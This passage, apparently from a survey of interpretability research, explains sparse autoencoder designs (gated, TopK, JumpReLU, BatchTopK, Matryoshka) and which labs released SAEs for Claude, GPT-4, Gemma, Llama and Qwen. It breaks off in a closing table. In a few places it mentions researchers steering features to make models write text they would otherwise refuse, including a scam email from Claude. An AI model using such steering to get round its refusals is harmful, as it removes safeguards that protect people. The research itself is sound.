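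Removing a feature at its usual strength tests that more directly. The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. A list of the most active features can therefore miss the ones that matter for the answer. Templeton and colleagues called this example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found only features for the input or the output.

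They also tested a simpler alternative for a few concepts. Using the same handful of examples that they had used to find a feature, they subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. This favours SAEs when there are only a few examples, but a probe trained on a large labelled dataset would be a harder test.

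Some features concerned deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into them, because a model trained on text about lying will represent lying whether or not it lies. They wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. They trained the dictionary on data that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, so it may lack features that matter mainly in such conversations.

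### Why the L1 penalty had to change

A month before Anthropic's paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had proposed a remedy for shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make every feature too weak. Suppose a single feature has a true strength of 2 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. The SAE chooses a strength a to minimise

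(2 − a)² + 0.1a

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − a) + 0.1, which is zero at a = 1.95. For a true strength s, the best value is s − λ/2, as long as that is positive. Every isolated feature therefore shrinks by the same amount, here 0.05, which is 2.5% of a strength of 2 but 25% of a strength of 0.2. Reducing λ reduces the shrinkage but also lets more features become active.

Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had proposed scaling the strengths back up after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this wasn't enough, because the penalty can also distort the directions the SAE learns.

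Google DeepMind researchers argued that the encoder has two jobs, deciding which features are active and estimating how strong they are, and that only the first needs a sparsity penalty. A gated SAE computes a gate value and a magnitude for each feature. The feature's strength equals the magnitude if the gate value is above zero, and is zero otherwise. Both numbers are computed from the same direction in the activation, with separate scales and constants, so gating adds few parameters to the encoder.

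Training the gate is harder, because a small change in its weights usually doesn't switch any feature on or off, and so gives training no signal. The researchers therefore used a loss with three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(sum of the positive gate values) + ‖x − x̂ᵍ‖²

The middle term pushes the gate values down. On its own it would close every gate, so the last term penalizes a poor reconstruction, x̂ᵍ, made by using the positive gate values as strengths. That reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the extra task doesn't change the feature directions.

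The extra reconstruction can increase the compute for each step by as much as 50%, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to make the comparison fair. They tested both kinds on gelu-1l, the one-layer model Nanda had used, and on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction. Human raters who didn't know which kind they were judging found the features about equally interpretable, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

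### OpenAI and GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty. Their activation function, TopK, keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Since k fixes the sparsity, the loss is just the reconstruction error, and the best strength in the example above is exactly 2. Researchers also don't have to search for a value of λ that gives the sparsity they want.

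To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, held the set of active features fixed and searched for better strengths. The strengths tended to go up in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. Correcting them closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two types, so TopK must help in other ways too.

They prevented most dead features with two changes. They started each feature's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK:

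1. Mark a feature as dead if it has not activated for about 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead features with the largest values for this token, typically 512 of them, and use them to reconstruct e.
4. Add the squared error of this second reconstruction to the loss, multiplied by a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead features therefore learn to represent what the live ones miss. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute. Without a remedy, up to 90% of features died in some of the team's experiments. In the largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, only 7% died. That left about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary had. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and training data differed, but both teams counted a feature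 as dead if it didn't activate over 10 million tokens.

### OpenAI's scaling laws and quality tests

Gao and colleagues objected to using a fixed compute budget as the only basis for choosing an SAE's size. People use a language model for its predictions, but they use an SAE for its features, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower error without having better ones. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single feature per token and reveal nothing about the model. So they also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula for the final error with n features, k of them active:

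L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 features and 0.30 for 16.8 million, where 1 is the error of always guessing the average activation. The second part of the formula doesn't depend on n. At k = 32 it is about 0.20, so on this fit no dictionary could have a lower error than that. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, or may have a structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

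Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train SAEs on GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so doubling the features required about 57% more data. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues' estimate, based on their work on rare concepts, was less favourable. If every feature needs a fixed number of examples, doubling the features requires twice the data. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

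When OpenAI put the SAE's reconstruction back into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure, but that score is inflated in the same way as Nanda's 92%, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. The compute comparison is a better measure of how much of GPT-4's ability the 16 million features left out.

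The other tests concerned the features themselves, and Gao and colleagues reported most of the results for GPT-2 Small:

- **Known concepts.** For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. TopK features generally did better than ReLU features, and both did much better than single numbers from the residual stream.
- **Explanations.** They described features by simple patterns of words and tested whether each pattern caught all the activations and nothing else. OpenAI's earlier scoring method had a weakness here. A feature for "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop" could get a high score with the description "stop", although that covers many cases where the feature is silent.
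- **Effects on the output.** They removed one feature at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the possible next tokens. Removing an SAE feature affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of them, compared with 60% for removing a number from the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally improved all of these results. Raising k, the number of features active per token, helped with the known concepts and made the effects more concentrated, but made the features harder to explain, so no value of k was best for everything. The team also reported that many of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept. It trained and tested the SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's more interesting behaviour.

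### Google DeepMind's JumpReLU

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, even though a full stop probably needs fewer than a technical term. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead gave each feature its own threshold. Its JumpReLU function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function, so the main novelty was in the training.

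Suppose that, for one token, the encoder computes pre-activations (values before the activation function) of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1 for three features. The table shows what happens to these, and to the pre-activations of two other tokens, when k is 1 and every threshold is 0.5.

| Pre-activations | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0 |
| 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 | 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 0 |
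| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For the first token, TopK and JumpReLU give the same result, while ReLU also keeps two weak values that may be interference. A ReLU encoder could remove them by subtracting 0.3 from every value, but this would also lower the strong feature to 1.7. TopK always keeps exactly one feature, so it drops a strong feature on one of the other two tokens and keeps a weak one on the other.

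JumpReLU SAEs penalize L0 directly. Each active feature adds λ to the loss whatever its strength, so making a feature weaker doesn't reduce the penalty while it stays active. For a single feature of strength s, leaving it out adds s² to the error, and including it adds λ to the penalty. With λ = 0.25, including the feature gives a lower loss when s is above 0.5, the threshold in the table.

Training can't adjust a threshold in the usual way, because moving it from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing for a token unless its pre-activation lies between the two values. For nearly every token, then, the slope of the loss is zero. But the average loss over all tokens does change, because some pre-activations do lie in that range. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from the tokens whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold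 if the feature reduces the error on those tokens by less than λ, and lowers it if the feature reduces the error by more. A very narrow window gives noisy estimates because few tokens fall inside it, and a wide one gives biased estimates.

The team compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs, each with 131,000 features, on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. It trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens. At the same sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs added less prediction loss than gated ones and about as much as TopK ones, or slightly less. They had few dead features without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and they took less compute to train than TopK SAEs because they don't have to rank the features for every token.

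The features were about as interpretable as before. Five raters judged 405 features from 81 SAEs and gave the three designs similar ratings. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote descriptions of features and predicted their activations from those descriptions, and the results differed only slightly between the designs. This automated test checked the descriptions on the same texts used to write them, so it is weak evidence that they hold for new text.

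JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These features were often hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a mild improvement and asked others to test it on other model families, since their published results came from only one.

The largest SAEs from the three labs differ in more than size, so their scores can't be ranked against one another.

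| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 9B |
| Activations | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through | Residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers |
| Largest SAE | 34 million features | 16 million features | 131,000 features |
| Activation function | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
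| Training data | Text similar to part of Claude's own training data | 40 billion tokens in passages of 64 | 8 billion tokens |
| Dead features in the largest SAE | 65% | 7% | Few |
| Main evaluation | Ratings by Claude, steering, removing features | Prediction loss, known concepts, explanations, effects on output | Added prediction loss, human and automated ratings |

### Which designs others took up

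The labs borrowed from each other throughout. Gao and colleagues took their rule for counting dead features from Anthropic and compared AuxK with Anthropic's earlier ghost gradients. They thanked Bricken, Templeton and Nanda, among others, for discussions. DeepMind used AuxK to train its TopK SAEs, and found that Anthropic's length-weighted penalty made resampling unnecessary in gated SAEs. Two Anthropic researchers, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly, tested gated and TopK SAEs against the company's own design in June 2024.

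Later designs outside the labs combined OpenAI's method of choosing features with DeepMind's threshold. Gao and colleagues had written that it would be better to fix the average number of active features than the number for each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) did this by choosing the largest values across a whole batch. If the three tokens in the table above form a batch and k is 1, BatchTopK keeps the three largest of the nine values, which are 2.0 from the first token and 2.0 and 1.5 from the second. The third token has no active features, and the result here is the same as with JumpReLU.

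A feature's activity shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a single JumpReLU threshold for all features. They estimate it from the smallest values kept in several batches. They use AuxK unchanged. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better than TopK and JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed the activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity tested, but it added less prediction loss only at the sparsest setting, k = 16. The researchers confirmed that the number of active features varied from token to token, from one to more than 80. They did not test whether people could interpret the features.

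BatchTopK soon spread to other work. *BehaviorBox* (2025) cites both OpenAI's paper and BatchTopK for the SAE it uses to find kinds of text on which two language models differ. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a network that generates molecules, and revives dead features by resampling, as Anthropic did in 2023. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in training and a threshold afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same combination. Other papers used DeepMind's designs. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied gated SAEs to models that play board games, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) used JumpReLU SAEs to study how models store facts. These examples are too few to show which design is the most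 common.

A problem called feature absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, and none of these activation functions solves it. Suppose one feature responds to female names and another to the name Lily. Reconstructing "Lily" takes both. An SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the female-name direction to the Lily feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that name. The general feature then responds to female names except Lily, so anyone who relies on it will miss some cases. Absorption is more troublesome than feature splitting because the general feature still looks correct on most examples.

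Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found an example of this in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one for female words and names activated on "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not.

Their remedy is to nest several dictionaries inside one another. Training adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ features, only the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the Lily feature is only in a larger dictionary, the smallest one has to reconstruct "Lily" without it, so the general feature has to stay active. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the nested SAE recovered the general features and an ordinary SAE did not. On Gemma 2 2B, nested SAEs had less absorption and were better at detecting and removing chosen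 concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. For these tests the researchers used BatchTopK and OpenAI's auxiliary loss.

Nanda co-wrote this paper, the BatchTopK paper and both of DeepMind's, so the designs come from overlapping groups. Others have since worked with the nested design. *Position* (2025) includes it in a study of whether SAEs learn the same features each time they are trained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it, but notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

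## Which sparse autoencoders were released, and what was kept private?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described their training methods in enough detail for others to copy, which is how the designs spread. Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders look at features from their commercial models but kept the SAEs for those models private. Google DeepMind published its SAEs, though only for its open Gemma models. Other groups have since released SAEs for two more open model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

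### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic published a viewer for features of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, the viewer shows texts that activate it to different degrees. Templeton and colleagues used such texts as one of their main kinds of evidence for interpreting features. Neither these texts nor the SAE's training data include conversations in Claude's chat format, so a feature that matters mainly in those conversations may look meaningless in the viewer. The researchers chose the example pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

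Anthropic does not appear to have released SAE weights for any Claude model. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in an online comment that all the Anthropic work he knew of was on proprietary models.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared the large SAE projects of that year. It listed three things as proprietary for both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: the model, the training text, and the ratio of the dictionary's size to the width of the residual stream. Releasing an SAE's weights would reveal that ratio, because the encoder is a table with one row per feature and one column per number in the activation. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also read off the width of Claude's residual stream. Keeping that width secret is a plausible reason for Anthropic to have withheld the weights, but the company doesn't seem to have said why it did.

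OpenAI released much more for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, than for its best model, GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (June 2024) announced a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and code for using them. For GPT-4, the company offered only a viewer for the SAE with 16 million features. According to OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, the code repository also contains training code and has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features from many SAEs, lets people browse GPT-2 Small dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features (*Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, 2024).

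The GPT-2 release is useful despite the model's age. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI reported most of their tests of feature quality for GPT-2 Small, so outsiders can repeat many of them with the same SAEs and model.

Outside researchers can check much less about GPT-4. They can open random features in the viewer and judge whether the texts shown for each one have anything in common. This lets them confirm OpenAI's statement that many features show no clear pattern, or activate on text unrelated to their usual concept. But they can't run new text through the SAE, remove a feature, or check OpenAI's estimate of how much worse GPT-4 becomes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

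### Gemma Scope

In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs at every layer of the two smaller models and at three layers of the largest.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers and sites | Features per SAE | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 layers: residual stream, MLP outputs, attention outputs | 16,000 and 66,000 | 4 and 8 billion |
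| 9B | All 42 layers: the same three sites | 16,000 and 131,000 | 4 and 8 billion |
| 2B and 9B | Residual stream at three layers of each | 1 million | 16 billion |
| 27B | Residual stream at three layers | 131,000 | 8 billion |
| 9B, chat version | Residual stream at three layers | 16,000 and 131,000 | 4 and 8 billion |

The first two rows cover most of the release. They include 408 SAEs, with two dictionary sizes at each of three sites in 68 layers. Including the larger dictionaries, the main release has more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap because small and large dictionaries at the same site reconstruct the same activations.

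For each combination, the team released several SAEs with different levels of sparsity, bringing the total to more than 2,000. Researchers can pick a very sparse SAE to get a short list of features for each token, or a less sparse one if they need the model to keep working well when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its original activations.

The team also released a set of transcoders for the 2B model. It provided dictionaries in seven sizes, from 16,000 to 1 million features, for one layer of each smaller model, so researchers can follow how features split as the dictionary grows.

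Most earlier SAE work on larger models had covered the residual stream at a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer, even though this made the project far more expensive, because tracing a computation requires features at every step between the input and the output.

The licence, CC-BY-4.0, allows anyone to copy, adapt and sell the SAEs as long as they credit the makers. But the release leaves out the data and code that outsiders would need to rerun the training. Nanda wrote that his team couldn't release the data and "didn't go to the effort" of releasing the code, so he didn't think the SAEs counted as true open source. The training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining text for Gemma 1, which Google has not published. The team did release Mishax, an internal tool it had used for much of the work.

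The missing training code is a smaller problem than the missing training text, because Lieberum and colleagues list the batch size, learning rate, starting values and other settings. A competent group could use these to write its own version, but if its SAEs differed from Google's, it couldn't tell whether the difference came from the text or the code. Outsiders can still test the released features on any text they like, which is what they need to retest most claims.

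### What Gemma Scope cost

Building Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues also put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the predictions that model learned to imitate.

Training a single SAE takes much less compute. For an SAE with 131,000 features, one training step took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. Each step used 4,096 activations, so training on 8 billion activations took about 2 million steps, or roughly a day.

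Supplying the activations fast enough was harder. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team built a system of shared servers so that several training runs could use the same data as it was read.

The team stored activations on disk because it wanted to train several SAEs on each set and retrain them at will. Generating activations as needed would have avoided most of the storage, but the team calculated that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

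Judging by these figures, a university group could probably train one SAE of this kind but not a full suite. Outsiders who want to study a model layer by layer therefore depend on someone with a large budget to release a suite.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a successor to Gemma Scope for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team trained over a trillion SAE and transcoder parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

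*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders for every layer of every model it covers, whereas the first Gemma Scope covered only three layers of its 27-billion-parameter model. The SAEs cover three sites, two dictionary sizes (16,000 and 256,000 features) and two levels of sparsity. Four layers of each model have more options, including residual-stream dictionaries of 1 million features. The researchers also fine-tuned a second copy of the full set for the chat version of each model.

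Half of the transcoders have an addition called a skip connection. An ordinary transcoder has to build the MLP's whole output from features. If part of that output is just a linear function of the input, the transcoder uses up features on it. A skip transcoder handles this part with an extra learned matrix S:

ŷ = Df + c + Sx

With a linear skip connection, the features only have to represent what the linear part misses. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the error at a given sparsity.

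The release also contains two kinds of model that work across layers. One is the crosscoder. The residual stream carries a concept forward from layer to layer, so SAEs trained on separate layers may each learn their own copy of it, while a crosscoder can learn it once. In Google DeepMind's version, each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and helps to reconstruct the activations at that layer and later ones. For each Gemma 3 model, the researchers trained crosscoders on four layers, ranging from 25% to 85% of the way through the model.

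Cross-layer transcoders do the same for MLP outputs and cover all the layers, but the researchers trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, probably because the transcoders grow quickly with the number of layers. Each feature needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. With the same number of features per layer, a 10-layer model needs 55 decoder matrices (10 + 9 + … + 1) and a 20-layer model needs 210. To save compute, the team initialized the cross-layer transcoders from the single-layer ones it had already trained, and skipped features that duplicated ones from earlier layers.

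For some settings, the researchers released several SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, so outsiders can check whether a feature appears in all of them or only one without training more SAEs themselves.

The licence is again CC-BY-4.0. The autoencoders for the base models were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text, so outsiders still can't repeat that training. For the chat versions, the researchers took user prompts from the public OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M collections and had Gemma write the replies. McDougall and colleagues mention releasing code as well as weights, but don't say whether that includes the training code.

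### SAEs for Llama

Because Meta published the weights of its Llama models, people outside the company could train SAEs on them. Llama Scope, released in October 2024 by He and colleagues at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes, covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, the researchers trained dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the mapping from the MLP's input to its output. They trained one dictionary of about 32,000 features and another of about 128,000 for each of these, making 256 in all. They call all of them SAEs, but the quarter trained on the mapping from the MLP's input to its output are transcoders.

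Llama Scope is smaller than Gemma Scope but easier to reproduce. Its training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and papers. The researchers also published their software for training, interpreting and displaying features. Someone with enough computing power could rerun the project with the same model, text and code, which isn't possible for either of Google DeepMind's suites.

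He et al. also tested OpenAI's TopK design on a model that OpenAI hadn't used. TopK SAEs used about 50 active features per token, compared with about 150 for ReLU SAEs, and reconstructed activations at least as well. This result independently supports one of the main technical claims of 2024, although it covers only reconstruction and sparsity.

In January 2025, the start-up Goodfire released one SAE for each of two models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE for the larger model is at layer 50 and has an average of 121 active features per token. The SAE for the smaller model is at layer 19 and has an average of 91. The 70-billion-parameter model is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma model, but researchers can't follow a computation through it with an SAE at only one layer.

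Goodfire also uses its SAEs in Ember, a commercial service that lets customers search for features in a model and steer it. The documentation and example notebooks for the free SAEs use Ember too, and the announcement ends with an invitation to companies that want similar work on their own models. The weights are free to download, so researchers who run Llama on their own machines don't need Ember.

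Goodfire tested steering as well as sparsity and reconstruction. It steered the models towards behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding anxious, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the replies from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. The announcement gives no scores.

### Qwen-Scope and its terms of use

Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in April 2026 and published a paper about it in May. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Each group has one SAE for every layer of its model, for a total of 544. All the SAEs work on the residual stream and use either 50 or 100 features per token.

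Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, a design that the Gemma and Llama suites don't cover. These models use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Alibaba trained dictionaries for these two models at up to 64 times the width of the residual stream, compared with 16 times for the other five.

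Alibaba Cloud says it trained the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. A feature that activates once in 10 million tokens would appear about 50 times in Alibaba's sample and 800 times in 8 billion tokens. Deng and colleagues report that almost none of the SAEs had a significant number of dead features, but a live feature can still be a poor match for a rare concept.

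Alibaba has not published the pretraining data. BestHub's *Alibaba's Qwen‑Scope*, a third-party review, lists the lack of training code as a drawback. The review is a weak source, but the other descriptions of the release mention only weights and a demonstration program. The reviewer also points out that the files are large. At 4 bytes per number, the SAE for one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.4 gigabytes, and a set for all 64 layers takes up about 215 gigabytes.

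People who only want to look at features can use Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope*. The site shows stored examples but doesn't accept new text for these SAEs.

The SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B have stricter terms than Gemma Scope. They come with a custom licence and a warning from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. Qwen forbids people to use interpretability tools to interfere with the model's capabilities "for non-scientific research purposes". It also forbids them to produce or spread harmful content that violates public order, good morals or "socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or incendiary content. Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the SAEs, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

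These terms could affect safety research. Researchers often steer a model into writing something it would normally refuse to write, to learn how its safeguards work. The first prohibition makes an exception for scientific work, but the second has no explicit exception, so whether a researcher may generate violent text for such an experiment depends on how Alibaba interprets the rule. CC-BY-4.0 has no comparable restriction, although people who use Gemma Scope must also accept Google's licence for the Gemma models.

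### Base models and chat models

Most of these SAEs were trained on the activations of base models, which have learned only to predict text. Chatbots are trained further on conversations, so their activations may differ. Outsiders who want to study a chatbot need to know whether an SAE for its base model still works.

Google DeepMind has the most experience with applying SAEs trained on a base model to its fine-tuned versions. McDougall et al. cite earlier work by the lab in which few features needed replacing when an SAE was moved from a base model to its chat version. Because of this result, they fine-tuned their base-model SAEs for the chat models instead of training new ones from scratch. A separate study by He et al. tested whether SAEs trained on a base model with passages of at most 1,024 tokens also worked on longer texts and on a fine-tuned version of Llama. Qwen tells users that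 it is usually reasonable to apply base-model SAEs to later versions of the model.

The evidence comes mostly from teams that had SAEs to offer, so users have reason to check it themselves. Measuring how much an SAE increases prediction loss on real conversations takes little compute. A small increase would not establish whether each feature means the same thing in both models.

Some SAEs avoid the problem because they were trained on chat models or chat data. Google DeepMind also trained all of its Gemma 3 SAEs on the chat versions. Of the seven models Alibaba covered, only Qwen3.5-27B had SAEs trained on its chat version. Goodfire had found in earlier work on Llama 3 8B that SAEs trained well on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and it built on that work for its 2025 release.

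### Smaller and more recent releases

Several groups have released SAEs for the small Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues studied in 2023. Both the models and their training text are open, which makes them good subjects for replication. But some groups documented their SAE training more fully than others. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), EleutherAI gives a training budget of 8.2 billion tokens for its SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, while another TopK release has no stated budget. For a ReLU release, the budget listed in the accompanying software is 2 billion tokens, close to the 1.97 billion implied by the SAE's settings (120,000 steps of 16,384 activations).

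The training passages also differed in length, from 128 tokens in the ReLU release to 2,049 in EleutherAI's. Someone comparing these SAEs may therefore attribute a difference to the activation function when it comes from the data.

At least one suite has appeared since Qwen-Scope. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, with about 41,000 features per layer. Its maker trained each SAE on only 110 million tokens, all from programming text. The features are meant to help train a small draft model, which predicts the next few tokens so that the large model can check them together and run faster. The suite is probably a poor guide to how the model handles anything other than code, but it shows that outsiders can cover every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model if they accept a much smaller training run.

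Interest in GPT-2 Small, the oldest of these models, has moved to other methods. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists SAE releases from May, June and July 2024. The next two additions, from November 2026, are a set of the model's ordinary neurons and ICA Lens, whose name refers to independent component analysis, the alternative that came closest to SAEs in the 2023 comparison on Pythia.

### Reasons for openness and secrecy

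Google DeepMind's main argument for releasing Gemma Scope was that SAEs were promising but immature. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to learn how to measure SAE quality, look for flaws in SAEs and find real tasks for them. They added that the cost of training kept people outside industry from helping. Nanda also said that his team tries to use open models wherever possible to make results easier to replicate.

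The lab also stood to gain from outside research on Gemma, which Google would otherwise have to pay for. It hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". By the time of Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues were less interested in new SAE designs and more interested in practical problems, such as explaining why a safeguard fails. Their suggested projects include testing SAEs against simpler methods, a comparison that a lab would have had little reason to invite if it only wanted to promote SAEs.

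OpenAI said it shared its work to help researchers train SAEs at scale. This explains why it released the paper and code, but its announcement gives no reason for keeping the GPT-4 SAE private. Zhengfu He and colleagues wanted to spare others from repeating the same expensive training, and hoped a shared set of features would give researchers a common way to describe their findings. Goodfire wanted to speed up interpretability research and also had a product to sell.

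Alibaba's reasons for releasing Qwen-Scope had more to do with building models. Deng and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly used SAEs to describe models after the fact, and that developers could also use SAE features to control and improve them. They released it partly so that others would find more such uses. They also call it an open foundation for research on Qwen models, which is similar to Google's hope for Gemma.

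Misuse could be another reason for caution, since Anthropic's researchers had shown that steering can make Claude write a scam email it otherwise refused. That risk is a weak reason to withhold SAEs for an open model, because anyone with the weights can already retrain the model to stop refusing. The risk would matter more if a company offered steering on a closed model.

The pattern of releases suggests that developers worried little about risks specific to SAEs. In every case here, SAE weights are public only if the underlying model's weights are public too. Once a company releases a model, an SAE reveals little more about it. If the company keeps the model closed, an SAE could reveal some details of the model's design while being of little use to outsiders.

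### Models that outsiders cannot study

Nobody outside the companies can use SAEs to study Claude, GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, because the weights are private. Google DeepMind's public SAEs cover Gemma, not Gemini. The models that outsiders can study in most depth have at most 35 billion parameters. Outsiders can also study one 70-billion-parameter model, but only a single layer of it.

When an open model has no public suite of SAEs, the obstacle is the cost of training them, which outsiders can do themselves, as the maker of the Qwen3.8 suite did.

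The largest SAEs are also private. Outsiders can download SAEs with up to about 1 million features, far fewer than the largest from OpenAI and Anthropic. They therefore can't check directly whether features stay readable in larger SAEs, or whether the extra features are worth having. OpenAI has suggested that a complete account of a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features.

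A company could give outsiders more access without publishing a model. It could run the model on text they submit and report how strongly each feature activates, or let them change a feature and see the new output. Goodfire's Ember offers this kind of access for Llama models. If Anthropic or OpenAI did the same, outsiders could test interpretations on difficult examples and check the effects of steering, though they would have to trust the company to report the activations correctly.

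The table sets out which of the shareable parts each maker released. A dash means that the maker announced nothing of the kind.

| SAEs | Feature viewer | Training code | SAE weights | Training text | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | Yes | – | – | Private | Private |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | – | Private | Private |
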